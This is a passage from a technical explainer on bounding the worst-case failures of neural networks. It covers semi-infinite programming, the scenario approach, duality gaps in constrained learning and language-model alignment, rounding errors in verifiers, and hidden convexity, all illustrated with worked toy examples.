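| 3 | ¼ | ¼ | 1½ |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method converges to w = 0 instead of −½, and the worst violation never drops below 1. But each round finds a violation half as large as the last, so someone who sees only the third column would conclude that the problem is nearly solved. A developer who patches every failure a red team reports, and sees milder failures each time, could be misled in the same way.

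Harwood and colleagues concede that the example may look contrived, because the search returns an unhelpful point every time. They add that similar behaviour arises more naturally in problems where the decision also changes which constraints apply.

They also give a sufficient condition for convergence. If the decisions and inputs come from closed, bounded sets and the functions are continuous, the method converges as long as each search finds a violation at least a fixed fraction α as large as the worst one. Any α above 0 is enough, even 1%. In the counterexample, the search finds a third of the worst violation, then a quarter, then a sixth, and the fraction shrinks towards zero.

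A search alone can't show that it has met even this seemingly weak requirement. To know that a violation of 0.3 is at least half of the worst, a developer needs proof that the worst is no more than 0.6, which is an upper bound on the inner problem. The method also needs an upper bound to show that no violation remains before it can stop.

Global methods get this bound by solving the inner problem exactly. Wang and Guo's convergence theorem assumes that every round globally solves both the choice of decision and the search over inputs. They can meet this assumption because they consider only polynomials. For a polynomial, a sequence of semidefinite programs gives bounds that approach the true optimum, and a matrix rank test can confirm that a bound is exact and recover the optimal point. *Bounding-Focused Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs*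 (2023) refines the exchange step by choosing constraints based on how much they raise the reported value, and by letting an added input change with the decision. Its algorithm still solves the inner problem globally in every round.

Nobody can find the globally optimal weights of a large network, so Wang and Guo's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary training. But a developer who only wants to bound the failures of one finished network can use weights from any training method, provided that someone then solves the inner problem or bounds it from above. Wong and Kolter's method bounds it throughout training, since it minimises a certified upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds.

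### Replacing the worst input with a distribution

Robey and colleagues instead apply Lagrangian duality to the training problem itself. Each allowed change δ to the picture x gives a constraint, loss(w, x + δ) ≤ t, and each constraint gets a multiplier, so the multipliers form a function λ(δ). They must be 0 or more because the constraints are inequalities. The variable t appears linearly and can take any value, so the dual is finite only if the multipliers for each picture integrate to 1. The multipliers for each picture are therefore a probability distribution over the allowed changes.

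The inner problem then becomes

maximise the average loss over changes δ drawn from λ, by choosing the distribution λ

This problem is linear in λ, however irregularly the loss varies with the pixels. For example, if a picture has only three allowed changes, with losses 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and λ gives them probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the average loss is 0.1p₁ + 0.3p₂ + 0.9p₃. It is largest when p₃ = 1, where it equals the worst-case loss of 0.9. But writing down the linear problem requires the loss at every allowed change, and a real picture has infinitely many.

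The two duals also bound the network's worst case from opposite sides. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual relaxes a maximisation, so any multipliers give an upper bound. Robey and colleagues' dual comes from a minimisation over t, so any multipliers give a lower bound. Drawing changes at random gives one such lower bound, and running a gradient attack gives another. A better distribution of changes raises the lower bound.

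For losses whose square has a finite average, Robey and colleagues derive a formula for the best distribution:

λ(δ) = max(0, loss(w, x + δ) − μ) / γ

Changes with a loss below the threshold μ get no probability. The others get probability in proportion to how far their loss exceeds μ, and γ scales the total to 1. In the proof, the two constants follow from a cap on how concentrated the distribution may be.

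For the spike network, with every input from −1 to 1 allowed, the average loss under this distribution is (2 + μ)/3, where μ is the threshold. A threshold of 0 gives 0.67, 0.5 gives 0.83, and 0.9 gives 0.97. The average approaches the true maximum of 1 only as the threshold approaches 1. By that point all the probability is on inputs right next to the peak, and choosing the threshold would require already knowing how high the peak is.

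Robey and colleagues state that their result does not show that solving the new problem finds the perturbations that achieve the maximum. They argue that training doesn't need those perturbations, because a developer can minimise the average over a suitable distribution instead. That may well be a good way to train a network, but it gives a tester no upper bound on the finished network's worst case.

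The algorithm also departs from the formula. Nobody knows μ and γ in advance, and the exact distribution would be hard to sample from, so Robey and colleagues set μ to 0 and sample from the resulting smoother distribution. Their sampler takes a gradient step that raises the logarithm of the loss, adds random noise scaled by a temperature, and projects the result back into the allowed set. As the temperature goes to zero, the noise disappears and the sampler becomes a gradient attack, which is the fast gradient sign method if it takes one step and projected gradient search if it takes several. Gradient attacks are therefore limiting cases of a sampler for an approximate distribution, and they fall well short of solving the linear problem.

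On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, their best network had an accuracy of 51.7% under a 20-step gradient attack, compared with 48.1% for standard adversarial training. The comparison suggests that the method trains better networks, although both figures are only attack results. (Robey and colleagues also bound a duality gap, but it concerns the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy in choosing the weights, and not the search for perturbations.)

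### A convergence theorem from 2025

Melcher, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Infinite Nonconvex Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give an algorithm for a harder problem, with a worst case in the objective as well as in the constraints:

minimise over w the largest value of φ(w, y) over y, subject to ψ(w, x) ≤ 0 for every x

Melcher and colleagues name adversarial robustness as a motivation, and they don't assume that either function is convex in w. Each iteration updates the inner variables y and x by gradient ascent, then updates w in a direction that reduces both the objective and any remaining constraint violation. They say theirs is the first convergence guarantee of this kind for the problems they study, with an explicit limit on the number of iterations.

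The guarantee is for reaching an approximate KKT point, where the violations are small and the gradients balance as they would at an optimum. A KKT point can still be far from the best solution, but Melcher and colleagues aim for one because they consider finding a true optimum intractable in general. The number of iterations needed to reach a tolerance ε grows like ε⁻³ for the gradient condition and ε^(−6θ) for the violations, where θ, between 0 and 1, describes how the constraints flatten out near the point where they hold. At θ = ½, both rates are ε⁻³, so a tolerance ten times tighter can take a thousand times as many iterations.

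The theorem covers the violations at all x, which an attack cannot do, but it assumes that the inner problems are easy to solve. The inner functions can be strongly concave, meaning that they curve downwards everywhere and have a single peak that gradient ascent will find. Alternatively, they can satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which any point with zero gradient is a global maximum. The second option applies only when the inner variable can take any value, so it excludes limited changes to a picture. The spike network meets neither condition, since its gradient is zero at 0.2 and its maximum is at 0.7. The reported experiments involve learning several tasks at once, where the inner variables are weights on the training examples rather than pixels or words.

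### Drawing the constraints at random

The *scenario approach* also enforces finitely many constraints, but it draws them at random and gives a weaker guarantee. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that a decision that meets N randomly drawn constraints will probably violate only a small portion of the others. They bound the *violation probability*, the chance that the decision violates a newly drawn constraint.

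The original theory requires the problem to be convex in the decision variables, but the constraints can depend on the inputs in an arbitrarily irregular way. The input distribution can be unknown. The draws only have to be independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the guarantee covers.

The guarantee rests on counting. A *support constraint* is one whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d of them, however many constraints there are. Imagine drawing N + 1 inputs, setting one aside and solving the problem with the rest. The solution violates the constraint from the missing input only if that constraint is a support constraint of the full problem. At most d of the N + 1 are, and since the draws are interchangeable, the missing one is equally likely to be any of them. The expected violation probability is therefore at most

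d/(N + 1)

*A note on the expected probability of constraint violation in sampled convex programs* (Calafiore, 2009) gives the exact value, with the expected number of support constraints in place of d.

The interval problem has two variables, c and t. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the smallest and largest draws determine the solution, which fails on any input outside the range between them. With 100 draws, it fails on an average of 2/101 of the interval, or about 2%.

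An average can hide an unlucky sample, so Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bound the chance that the violation probability exceeds a given level ε. For two variables, this chance is at most

(1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1)

With 100 draws and ε = 5%, the formula gives 3.7%. It is exact for problems in which the number of support constraints always equals the number of variables, including the interval problem.

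All of this limits how often the decision fails, not how badly. Kanamori and Takeda (2010), in *Worst-Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty*, derive a separate bound on the size of the worst violation. In the interval problem, the frequency of violations limits their size. If the draws miss 2% of the interval, the true worst distance can exceed the reported one by at most 0.02, because distance changes no faster than x does. The spike network has no such limit unless its slope is bounded. Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2015), in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*, bound the gap between the sampled problem's optimal value and the optimal value with every constraint enforced, again probabilistically.

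### Why adversarial inputs void the guarantee

The counting argument relies on the missing input being interchangeable with the others. Inputs from an adversarial search are not interchangeable, because the search picks them for their effect on the model and each round depends on the previous one.

In the interval problem, suppose a search has collected 1,000 inputs, all between 0.2 and 0.6 and including both ends. With N = 1,000, the formula gives an expected violation of about 0.2%, but the solution, c = 0.4 with t = 0.2, has a true violation probability of 60%. A better search might return only 0 and 1. The solution would then have no violations, although the formula gives an expected violation of 67% for two inputs. Adversarial inputs can produce a better model than random ones, but they don't provide an estimate of its violation probability.

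Running the same attack from independent random starts doesn't solve this. If the model stays fixed, the attack's outputs are independent draws, but they come from the attack's own distribution rather than the distribution of inputs a user would send. Once the developer retrains the model on these outputs, the attack's distribution changes too.

*Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies problems in which the decision affects the distribution that constraints are drawn from. Its finite-sample guarantee covers a new decision computed from independent samples of the distribution that a fixed earlier decision produces. It bounds how often the new decision would violate constraints from that same distribution. If attackers adapt after the developer releases the new model, the bound still refers to their earlier behavior.

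A developer can train on adversarial inputs and then test the finished model on fresh random draws. This restores a statistical guarantee for the distribution the draws come from.

### Extensions to non-convex problems

Choosing a network's weights is not a convex problem, and even if it were, d would be the number of weights. VGG16 has 138 million parameters, so bringing d/(N + 1) down to 1% would take about 14 billion random inputs.

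Without convexity, the number of support constraints can exceed d. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) shows a small problem in which all six constraints are support constraints. The paper therefore sets no limit on the number in advance. The developer solves the problem, then looks for a smaller group of the sampled inputs that would have produced the same solution on its own. The size of this group, k, determines the guarantee.

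The reasoning is similar to that for ordinary testing. Any group of k inputs determines a decision, and the other N − k inputs are independent tests of it. If the decision would fail on more than a share ε of new inputs, the chance that it passes all N − k tests is at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). The theorem adds these chances over every group, since nobody knows beforehand which group will determine the final decision.

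If 6 of 1,000 samples are needed to reproduce the solution, the violation probability is at most 5.4%, with a one-in-a-million chance that this bound is wrong. The bound rises to 7.7% if 11 samples are needed, and to 76% if 500 are needed, which is too high to be useful.

This version of the theory applies to any fixed procedure that turns samples into a decision, including a numerical algorithm that returns a suboptimal answer, as long as the decision satisfies every sampled constraint. In practice, it is hard to find a small group of samples. The simplest way is to remove the samples one at a time and solve the problem again after each removal. For a neural network, this could take a thousand training runs, and it isn't clear that the resulting group would be small.

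Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, extend a sharper bound from the convex theory to non-convex problems, but they place a stricter requirement on the procedure. Adding a new sample must change the decision if and only if the decision doesn't already satisfy that sample. Ordinary neural-network training doesn't meet this condition, because an extra example usually shifts the weights a little even when the network already gets it right.

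Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, point out that k can in general be as large as N, so nobody can know in advance how many samples will be enough. They avoid this problem for constraints of the form g(w) ≤ b(x), where the decision w and the uncertain quantity x are on opposite sides. For each such constraint, only the sample with the smallest b(x) matters, so k is at most the number of constraints that each sample contributes. The bound then holds for any feasible decision, even a suboptimal one, and takes almost no computation. They apply it to choosing which power stations to switch on, using Spanish electricity demand records. A network's loss doesn't separate in this way, because the network multiplies its weights by the input.

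The scenario approach applies to adversarial error if each sample is a picture together with all its allowed changes. The violation probability is then the chance that a new picture has at least one allowed change that makes the network fail. But to use the theorem, the developer needs a certificate for each sampled picture showing that the network withstands every allowed change to it. A gradient search that finds no failures doesn't establish this.

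## When a duality gap makes a result unreliable

A dual bound can be an upper or a lower bound, depending on the problem. Dvijotham and colleagues fix a network and maximise over its inputs, so their dual value is an upper bound on how badly that network can fail. When researchers use duality to train networks, they minimise over models, and the dual value is a lower bound on the loss that the best model could achieve. This lower bound gives no information about the safety of any particular model.

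### Bounds on one model and bounds on all models

*Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies the second kind of problem, in which a developer wants the lowest average loss on a task while keeping other averages, such as a failure rate, within limits. Suppose the limit on failures is 5% and the developer has only three models to choose from.

| Model | Task loss | Failure rate |
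|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10% |
| B | 0.30 | 0% |
| C | 0.28 | 4% |

Model A exceeds the limit, so the best choice is C, with a loss of 0.28. The dual puts a price μ ≥ 0 on failures above the limit and finds the model that minimises the Lagrangian,

task loss + μ·(failure rate − 0.05)

At μ = 1, the three values are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.27, so the dual value is the smallest, 0.15. For any model within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression can't exceed that model's task loss. The minimum is therefore a lower bound on 0.28, the lowest task loss within the limit, for every μ. The highest lower bound is 0.20, at μ = 2, where A and B tie. The duality gap is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08.

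The bound of 0.20 is the same whether the developer releases A, B or C. It shows that no model on the list can meet the limit with a task loss below 0.20, but it doesn't show that the released model meets the limit.

The dual value is easier to misread when the objective itself measures failure. Robey and colleagues look for the network with the lowest adversarial loss among those that are accurate enough on unmodified images. If the dual value were 0.3, no network in the class could meet the accuracy requirement with an adversarial loss below 0.3. The network the developer trained could still have an adversarial loss of 0.9.

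### Loose bounds and invalid bounds

A dual bound over inputs gives an upper bound on the worst case, as a safety claim requires, but it can be loose. For the spike network, whose true maximum is 1, the triangle relaxation gives a valid but useless bound of 510. Dvijotham and colleagues note that earlier relaxations offered no way to predict how tight a bound would be before computing it.

One way to tighten the bound is to keep the whole network in one piece. The verifier makes a copy z of the input x, drops the equation z = x, and maximises

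f(z) + μ(x − z)

with x and z each free between −1 and 1. At μ = 0 the maximum is exactly 1, so there is no duality gap. But the verifier now has to maximise f(z) − μz, which is as hard as finding the spike in the first place. Suppose it uses a gradient search that starts at z = 0.2.

| μ | Exact dual value | Value with gradient search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.03 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

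At μ = 0 the gradient is zero and the search stays where it started. At μ = 0.1 it drifts left, away from the spike. At μ = −0.1 the slope happens to lead to the spike, and a search with small enough steps gets the right answer. The verifier keeps the lowest of the three values, because the lowest valid bound is the tightest. It therefore discards the one correct value and reports 0, which is below the true maximum. This choice favours the multipliers for which the search fails worst.

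A bound from weak duality is valid only if the value used for the inner maximum is exact or too high, and an attack may return one that is too low. Dvijotham and colleagues split the problem into pieces small enough to maximize exactly, but this gives a looser bound. A verifier could also keep larger pieces and compute an upper bound on each one, for example by branch and bound.

The dual over models can go wrong in the same way, but with the error in the opposite direction. It needs the exact minimum of the Lagrangian, but training may stop at a worse model. If μ is 0 and training finds only model B, the reported lower bound is 0.30, although C achieves 0.28 within the limit. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) assumes that training always gets within some error ρ of the minimum. Subtracting ρ would give a valid lower bound, but training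 a large network doesn't reveal ρ.

### Why the gap shrinks when there are many small choices

The gap of 0.08 exists because the developer can't choose something halfway between A and B. Suppose the developer can use a different model for each of n equally common categories of input, and each model has the same loss and failure rate in every category. With two categories, using A in one and B in the other gives a failure rate of 5% and a loss of 0.20, so the gap disappears. With three categories, the best choice is to use each model once, for a loss of 0.227. For any odd n the gap is 0.08/n, or about 0.0008 with 101 categories.

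This is an example of the Shapley–Folkman lemma from mathematical economics. Some problems add up many separate choices linked by m shared constraints. If such a problem is relaxed to allow averages of choices, it has a solution that needs averages in at most m + 1 places and uses ordinary choices everywhere else. The loss from replacing those few averages with ordinary choices doesn't grow with the number of choices, so it shrinks as a share of the total.

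Verification also sums many separate terms, one or two for each neuron, but each neuron adds its own constraints. The number of constraints grows as fast as the number of terms, so the lemma allows nearly every term to be an average and gives no useful limit on the gap, however large the network is.

### The theorems for rich function classes

Chamon and colleagues extend the division into categories to the limit where a model can behave differently on every input. They prove that for classification problems the gap is then exactly zero, even with non-convex losses, if two main conditions hold. The data must be *non-atomic*, meaning that no single input has positive probability, so the developer can split any group of inputs into smaller ones. The class of models must be *decomposable*, meaning that for any two models in the class, it also contains the model that matches one on a given set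 of inputs and the other everywhere else. Neither condition is necessary if the losses are convex in the model's output. In both cases, some model must also satisfy every constraint by some margin.

The non-convex case relies on Lyapunov's theorem on vector measures. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) explains that the set of achievable combinations of average losses is convex under these conditions, even though the individual losses are not. In the three-model example, splicing A and B together gives every combination on the straight line between their average losses.

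Real networks are a smaller class, so Chamon and colleagues add an error term. They take all averages of networks' outputs, together with their limits, and assume that some single network comes within an average distance ν of each. If the loss changes by at most M per unit of output and Λ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly tightened problem, then

duality gap ≤ (1 + Λ)·M·ν

With M = 1, Λ = 2 and ν = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.03. Training on a finite sample adds a second term of the same form, in which the sampling error ζ replaces Mν and the largest of several such sums replaces Λ.

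Strictly speaking, text violates the first assumption, because a common prompt such as "hello" has positive probability and a developer can't split it in two. This probably matters little if every prompt is rare, for the same reason that 101 categories left almost no gap.

Decomposability is more of a problem. Rahimi and colleagues list finite-dimensional parametric families, which include networks of a fixed size, among the classes that lack it. Chamon and colleagues require it only of the enlarged class of averages and limits, but one network must then approximate every average of arbitrarily many networks to within ν. Elenter and colleagues say that enough neurons can make ν as small as desired, but that finding its exact value is generally not straightforward.

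More neurons also require more data. Chamon and colleagues give a formula for ζ based on the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a class of models can fit. For a VC dimension of one million, which is modest for a modern network, and a loss between 0 and 1, it takes about 2.2 billion samples to bring ζ down to 0.1. The theorem therefore can't be used to guarantee a small gap for real networks, though their gaps may still be small, since bounds of this kind are often far above the true value.

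The theorem makes two further assumptions that matter for safety. First, the losses must change gradually with the output. A failure count jumps from 0 to 1, so a developer has to replace it with a smooth approximation. Second, at least one network must keep every loss below its limit by more than Mν. No network can have fewer than zero failures, so the theorem doesn't cover a requirement that the model never fail.

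Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for adversarial training with a convex loss. They assume that adversarial losses measured on a sample are close to the true averages for every network in the class. They say this doesn't follow from the classical results, though they cite growing evidence for it. Their dual also contains the exact worst change to each picture, which their algorithm replaces with a sampled one. Sampling can make the computed value too low, and imperfect training can make it too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

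### Recovering a model from the dual

Even if the gap is zero, the developer has to find a model that meets the constraints. The usual algorithm trains a model at the current multipliers, raises the multiplier of any constraint the model violates, lowers the others, and repeats. In the three-model example, training selects A whenever μ is below 2. A fails too often, so μ rises. Once μ is above 2, training selects B, and μ falls. μ settles near 2, but the model keeps switching between A and B, and training never selects C, the best permitted model.

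Elenter and colleagues observed this with a real network. They trained it on COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, to predict whether a person would reoffend, with constraints to keep the prediction nearly unchanged if the person's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the network violated at least one constraint in 85% of the training iterations they plotted, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would probably have produced a network that violated a constraint.

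For convex problems, averaging solves this. *Convergence analysis of approximate primal solutions in dual first-order methods* (2015) describes keeping a running average of the successive solutions as the usual method for non-smooth convex problems. But the average of two networks' weights can behave like neither network, so the non-convex theorems usually cover a random mixture, which picks one of the saved models at random for each prediction. Mixing A and B equally gives a 5% failure rate and a loss of 0.20, which equals the dual value. Elenter and colleagues consider such mixtures impractical because the developer has to store a growing number of models, and add that randomness makes decisions harder to explain.

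Chamon and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian nearly meets the constraints. In the example, B is that minimiser, but A has the same Lagrangian value, so training could return A instead. Elenter and colleagues prove a stronger result that covers every minimiser at the optimal multipliers. It requires convex losses, a strongly convex objective (one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere), and constraints that don't become redundant near the solution. In the ideal, unparametrised problem, these assumptions rule out ties like the one between A and B.

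Their bound on how far the constraint values can be from those of the ideal solution grows with the square root of ν, whereas the bound on the duality gap grows with ν. With one constraint, multipliers that sum to 2, ν = 0.01 and all other constants equal to 1, the duality gap is at most 0.03. The bound on the constraint error is 0.98, which is too loose to be useful if the constraint is a failure rate. Dividing ν by 100 and changing nothing else reduces the bound on the gap to 0.0003, but the bound on the constraint error only to 0.098.

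The experimental results look better than the bound. On COMPAS, the last network and a random mixture of networks had similar accuracy and met the constraints about equally well. The largest constraint violation fell by up to a factor of ten as Elenter and colleagues made the model more expressive. These results support using the last network in practice, provided someone then measures its constraint values on new data.

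Rahimi and colleagues ask how much of the problem would remain with unlimited data. The slope of the dual value with respect to μ equals the constraint violation of the model that training selects. In the example, the slope is 0.05 below μ = 2 and −0.05 above it. At the kink, the dual is consistent with every slope in between, including 0, which corresponds to a failure rate of exactly 5%. But none of the three models has that rate. The dual determines only an average over A and B. Rahimi and colleagues' *closure-realization gap* measures how far the constraint values implied by the dual can be from those of actual optimal models. If the gap is zero, as when the dual has no kink at its optimum, enough data will yield a single model that is nearly optimal and nearly feasible. Otherwise, a violation up to the size of the gap can remain. The result covers kernel methods rather than neural networks,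 and it needs an extra assumption about how the trained models behave as the data grows.

### Constrained alignment of language models

Developers can train a language model to earn a high reward for helpfulness while keeping its average safety score above a limit. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proves that this problem has no duality gap over the set of all policies, where a policy assigns probabilities to every possible answer to each prompt. Its dual is a smooth convex function with an explicit formula. The averaging that caused trouble with classifiers is harmless here, because a policy that answers like A half the time and like B the other half is itself a policy. (These problems maximise a reward, so the dual value is an upper bound, but on the reward of the best possible policy rather than on any model's failures.)

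A language model can't represent every policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, bounds the duality gap by a multiple of the distance between the policies a model can represent and all policies. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that methods that alternate between updating the model and the multipliers often fail to converge, and that methods that compute the multipliers once don't reach the optimum among the models that training can produce. Their own method also alternates, and they prove that dual methods can find an optimal constrained policy "up to an LLM parametrization gap". Nobody can measure that gap directly for a large model, so the bound and the proof are reasons to expect the training to work, but a developer still has to test the result.

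*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives a guarantee with an explicit sample size, but the guarantee covers a uniform mixture of all the policies produced during training, not the last one. One term in the bound also grows with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible answers, divided by the number of samples collected during training. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of ten tokens. The theorem shows that the method converges in principle, but no feasible amount of data would make this term small.

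All these constraints apply to averages. A model that meets a 1% limit on unsafe answers could give unsafe answers to the same 1% of prompts every time, and an attacker would look for those prompts.

### Rounding errors

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested whether rounding errors can produce false certificates in networks that classify MNIST digits. They changed a picture in tiny steps until the network's label flipped, measured the total change, and asked a verifier to certify that no change of that size could flip the label. They already had a counterexample, so every certificate the verifier issued in this test was wrong.

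β-CROWN, on which the competition winner α,β-CROWN builds, certified 53 of 2,078 such pictures, for a network with a single hidden neuron. A verifier based on integer programming certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 16%, for an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons.

Jin and colleagues placed every test right at the boundary, where a tiny error can change the answer, so these rates don't mean that 16% of all certificates are false. For the neural networks, they also measured the size of each change with ordinary rounded arithmetic, so some changes may have been slightly larger than the certified limit. They checked how much this matters on linear classifiers for MNIST. The highest success rate there was 23% with ordinary arithmetic and 0.16% with a guaranteed upper bound on the size of the change, while a sound certificate should allow no successes at all.

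Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified limit doesn't reliably solve the problem, because rounding errors depend on the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers on which the attack still worked with a margin of 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that provably contains the exact value. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero. The equivalent for a dual bound is to round up both the maximum of every piece and the final sum.

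### Checks for a claimed dual bound

- Find out whether the optimisation is over inputs or over models. Only a dual over inputs can limit the failures of the model at hand.
- Check how the inner problem was solved. An exact formula or a proven upper bound is acceptable, but a gradient search, a sampler or a red team is not.
- Evaluate the model on the worst inputs anyone has found. If its loss on any of them exceeds the bound, the bound is invalid.
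- Compare the bound with the best attack. A theorem about small gaps narrows the range between them only if someone has measured its constants.
- Check whether a guarantee from constrained training covers the released model or a random mixture of models, and whether it limits an average or every input.
- Look at how close the bound is to the threshold. If the difference is tiny and the software doesn't control rounding, the certificate may be false.

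## When a search amounts to a proof, and why this is rare

A gradient search normally can't be relied on to find the inner maximum of a dual bound, because it may stop at a lower value. On some problems, though, it can stop only at the maximum, and on others, we can derive an upper bound from the values it finds if we know one more fact about the loss.

### Concave inner problems

Gradient ascent finds the maximum of a concave function. A network's loss is rarely concave in its input, but a penalty on moving the input can make the problem concave. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from a picture x₀ and maximise

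loss(x) − γ·‖x − x₀‖²

where ‖x − x₀‖² is the sum of the squared pixel changes and γ is the price of moving. The penalty curves downwards at a rate of 2γ in every direction. If the loss never curves upwards at a rate above L, the whole expression is strongly concave once 2γ exceeds L. (The paper's condition is γ ≥ L, which also covers other measures of distance.) This is one way to meet the strong concavity that Melcher and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes.

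Strong concavity also limits how far a search can be from the maximum. If the expression curves downwards at a rate of at least m, its maximum exceeds the current value by at most the squared length of the gradient divided by 2m. With m = 2 and a gradient of length 0.1, the difference is at most 0.0025. A tester who stops early can add that amount to the current value to get an upper bound on the maximum.

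Let φ be the maximum for one picture. By definition, the loss at any changed picture is at most φ plus γ times the squared distance moved. Averaging over a test set gives

average loss under attack ≤ γρ + average of φ

for any attack whose squared distances average at most ρ. The attacker can spend this budget unevenly, leaving most pictures alone and moving a few a long way. The bound therefore also covers an attacker who moves every picture by up to √ρ.

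For one value of ρ, the search finds the worst case. Suppose γ = 1 and the search moves two pictures by squared distances of 0.1 and 0.3, to points where their losses are 0.5 and 0.7. Both values of φ are 0.4, and the average squared distance is 0.2. The bound for ρ = 0.2 is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. This equals the average loss the search found, so no attack with an average squared distance of at most 0.2 can cause a higher average loss.

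This bounds the average loss, so it limits adversarial error but not the loss on the single worst picture. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a misclassified picture has a loss of at least 0.69, because its correct label has a probability of at most ½. Dividing the bound by 0.69 therefore gives a ceiling on the adversarial error. To cover pictures outside the test set, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term, which they concede may be too large for practical use where security is critical.

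The guarantee covers only small changes. On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues found that a penalty of about 0.37 on changes to the input made the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the training pictures. When they halved the penalty, which allows larger changes, and trained again, concavity failed for over 10% of the pictures, and they say their method then becomes a heuristic like the others. The 98% comes from measuring the curvature at each training picture, which they describe as an approximate check. The curvature may be different at the points the search visits later.

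When γ is 0.37, the term γρ alone reaches 0.69 at a distance of about 1.4, which is just under 0.05 per pixel if the change is spread evenly over all 784 pixels. Beyond that distance, the ceiling on adversarial error is above 100%, so it is useless. The earlier MNIST certificates allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel, which can add up to a distance of 2.8.

For ReLU networks no penalty γ is large enough, because the loss can have sharp corners where its upward curvature is unlimited. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions instead, but smoothness doesn't help much if the loss has a narrow spike. Suppose we replace each straight side of the spike network's peak with a parabola that rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at the top. The upward curvature is then 2 million, so γ has to exceed 1 million. The penalty for moving the 0.001 from the edge of the spike to its top is then greater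 than the 1 unit of loss gained. The search reliably finds the best move, but only because the penalty outweighs any gain from entering the spike from outside. For changes of up to 0.1, γρ is at least 10,000, while the true maximum loss is 1.

### Hidden convexity

Some problems look non-convex but have an equivalent convex form. *A survey of hidden convex optimization* (Xia, 2019) collects many of them. The most relevant is maximising a quadratic function under a single quadratic constraint.

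For example, take x² − x with the constraint x² ≤ 1. A gradient search that starts at 0.8 climbs to x = 1 and stops there with a value of 0. The true maximum is 2, at x = −1. Now add the constraint with a multiplier of 1.5:

x² − x + 1.5(1 − x²) = 2 − ½(x + 1)²

The right-hand side never exceeds 2, and the added term is never negative for an allowed x, so x² − x can't exceed 2 there either. The new function is also concave, so a gradient search on it reaches x = −1 from any start.

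A theorem called the *S-lemma* guarantees that problems of this kind have a multiplier that makes the bound exact, whatever the number of variables, as long as the maximum is finite and some point satisfies the constraint strictly. With two constraints, such multipliers may not exist. *Hidden convexity of quadratic systems and its application to quadratic programming* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. The version here adds the condition x ≥ 0 to the problem above.

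| Constraints | Allowed x | True maximum | Best dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² ≤ 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x² ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x² ≤ x | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same allowed inputs and the same objective. They differ only in how the constraints are written, and that is enough to create or remove the gap.

When the constraint is a limit on distance from a point, an ordinary search can sometimes prove that it has found the true maximum. Xia cites a result that such a problem has at most one local optimum that isn't global. So if a search finds two local maxima with different values, the higher one must be the true maximum. In the example, finding both 0 at x = 1 and 2 at x = −1 proves that the maximum is 2. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on their network, but could not prove in this way that they had found the maximum, because no theorem limits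 how many local maxima a network's loss can have.

If an image classifier's score were a quadratic function of the pixels, this theory would give its exact worst case under a limit on the total squared change. Limiting each pixel separately instead creates one constraint per pixel, and the problem then includes MAXCUT as a special case. MAXCUT is the NP-hard graph problem that Raghunathan and colleagues' bound resembles.

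Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, get exact answers from a different structure. Turned round for maximisation, their networks output the largest of several pieces, where each piece is the smallest of several linear functions. Every piece is concave, so one could maximise each separately and keep the highest result. (Their method combines the pieces into one convex program.) The spike network has this form:

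f(x) = the larger of 0 and min(1000(x − 0.699), 1000(0.701 − x))

A gradient search on the original network never leaves x = 0.2. When the same function is written in pieces, the second piece has a slope of 1,000 at 0.2, so a search on that piece climbs to the peak at 0.7.

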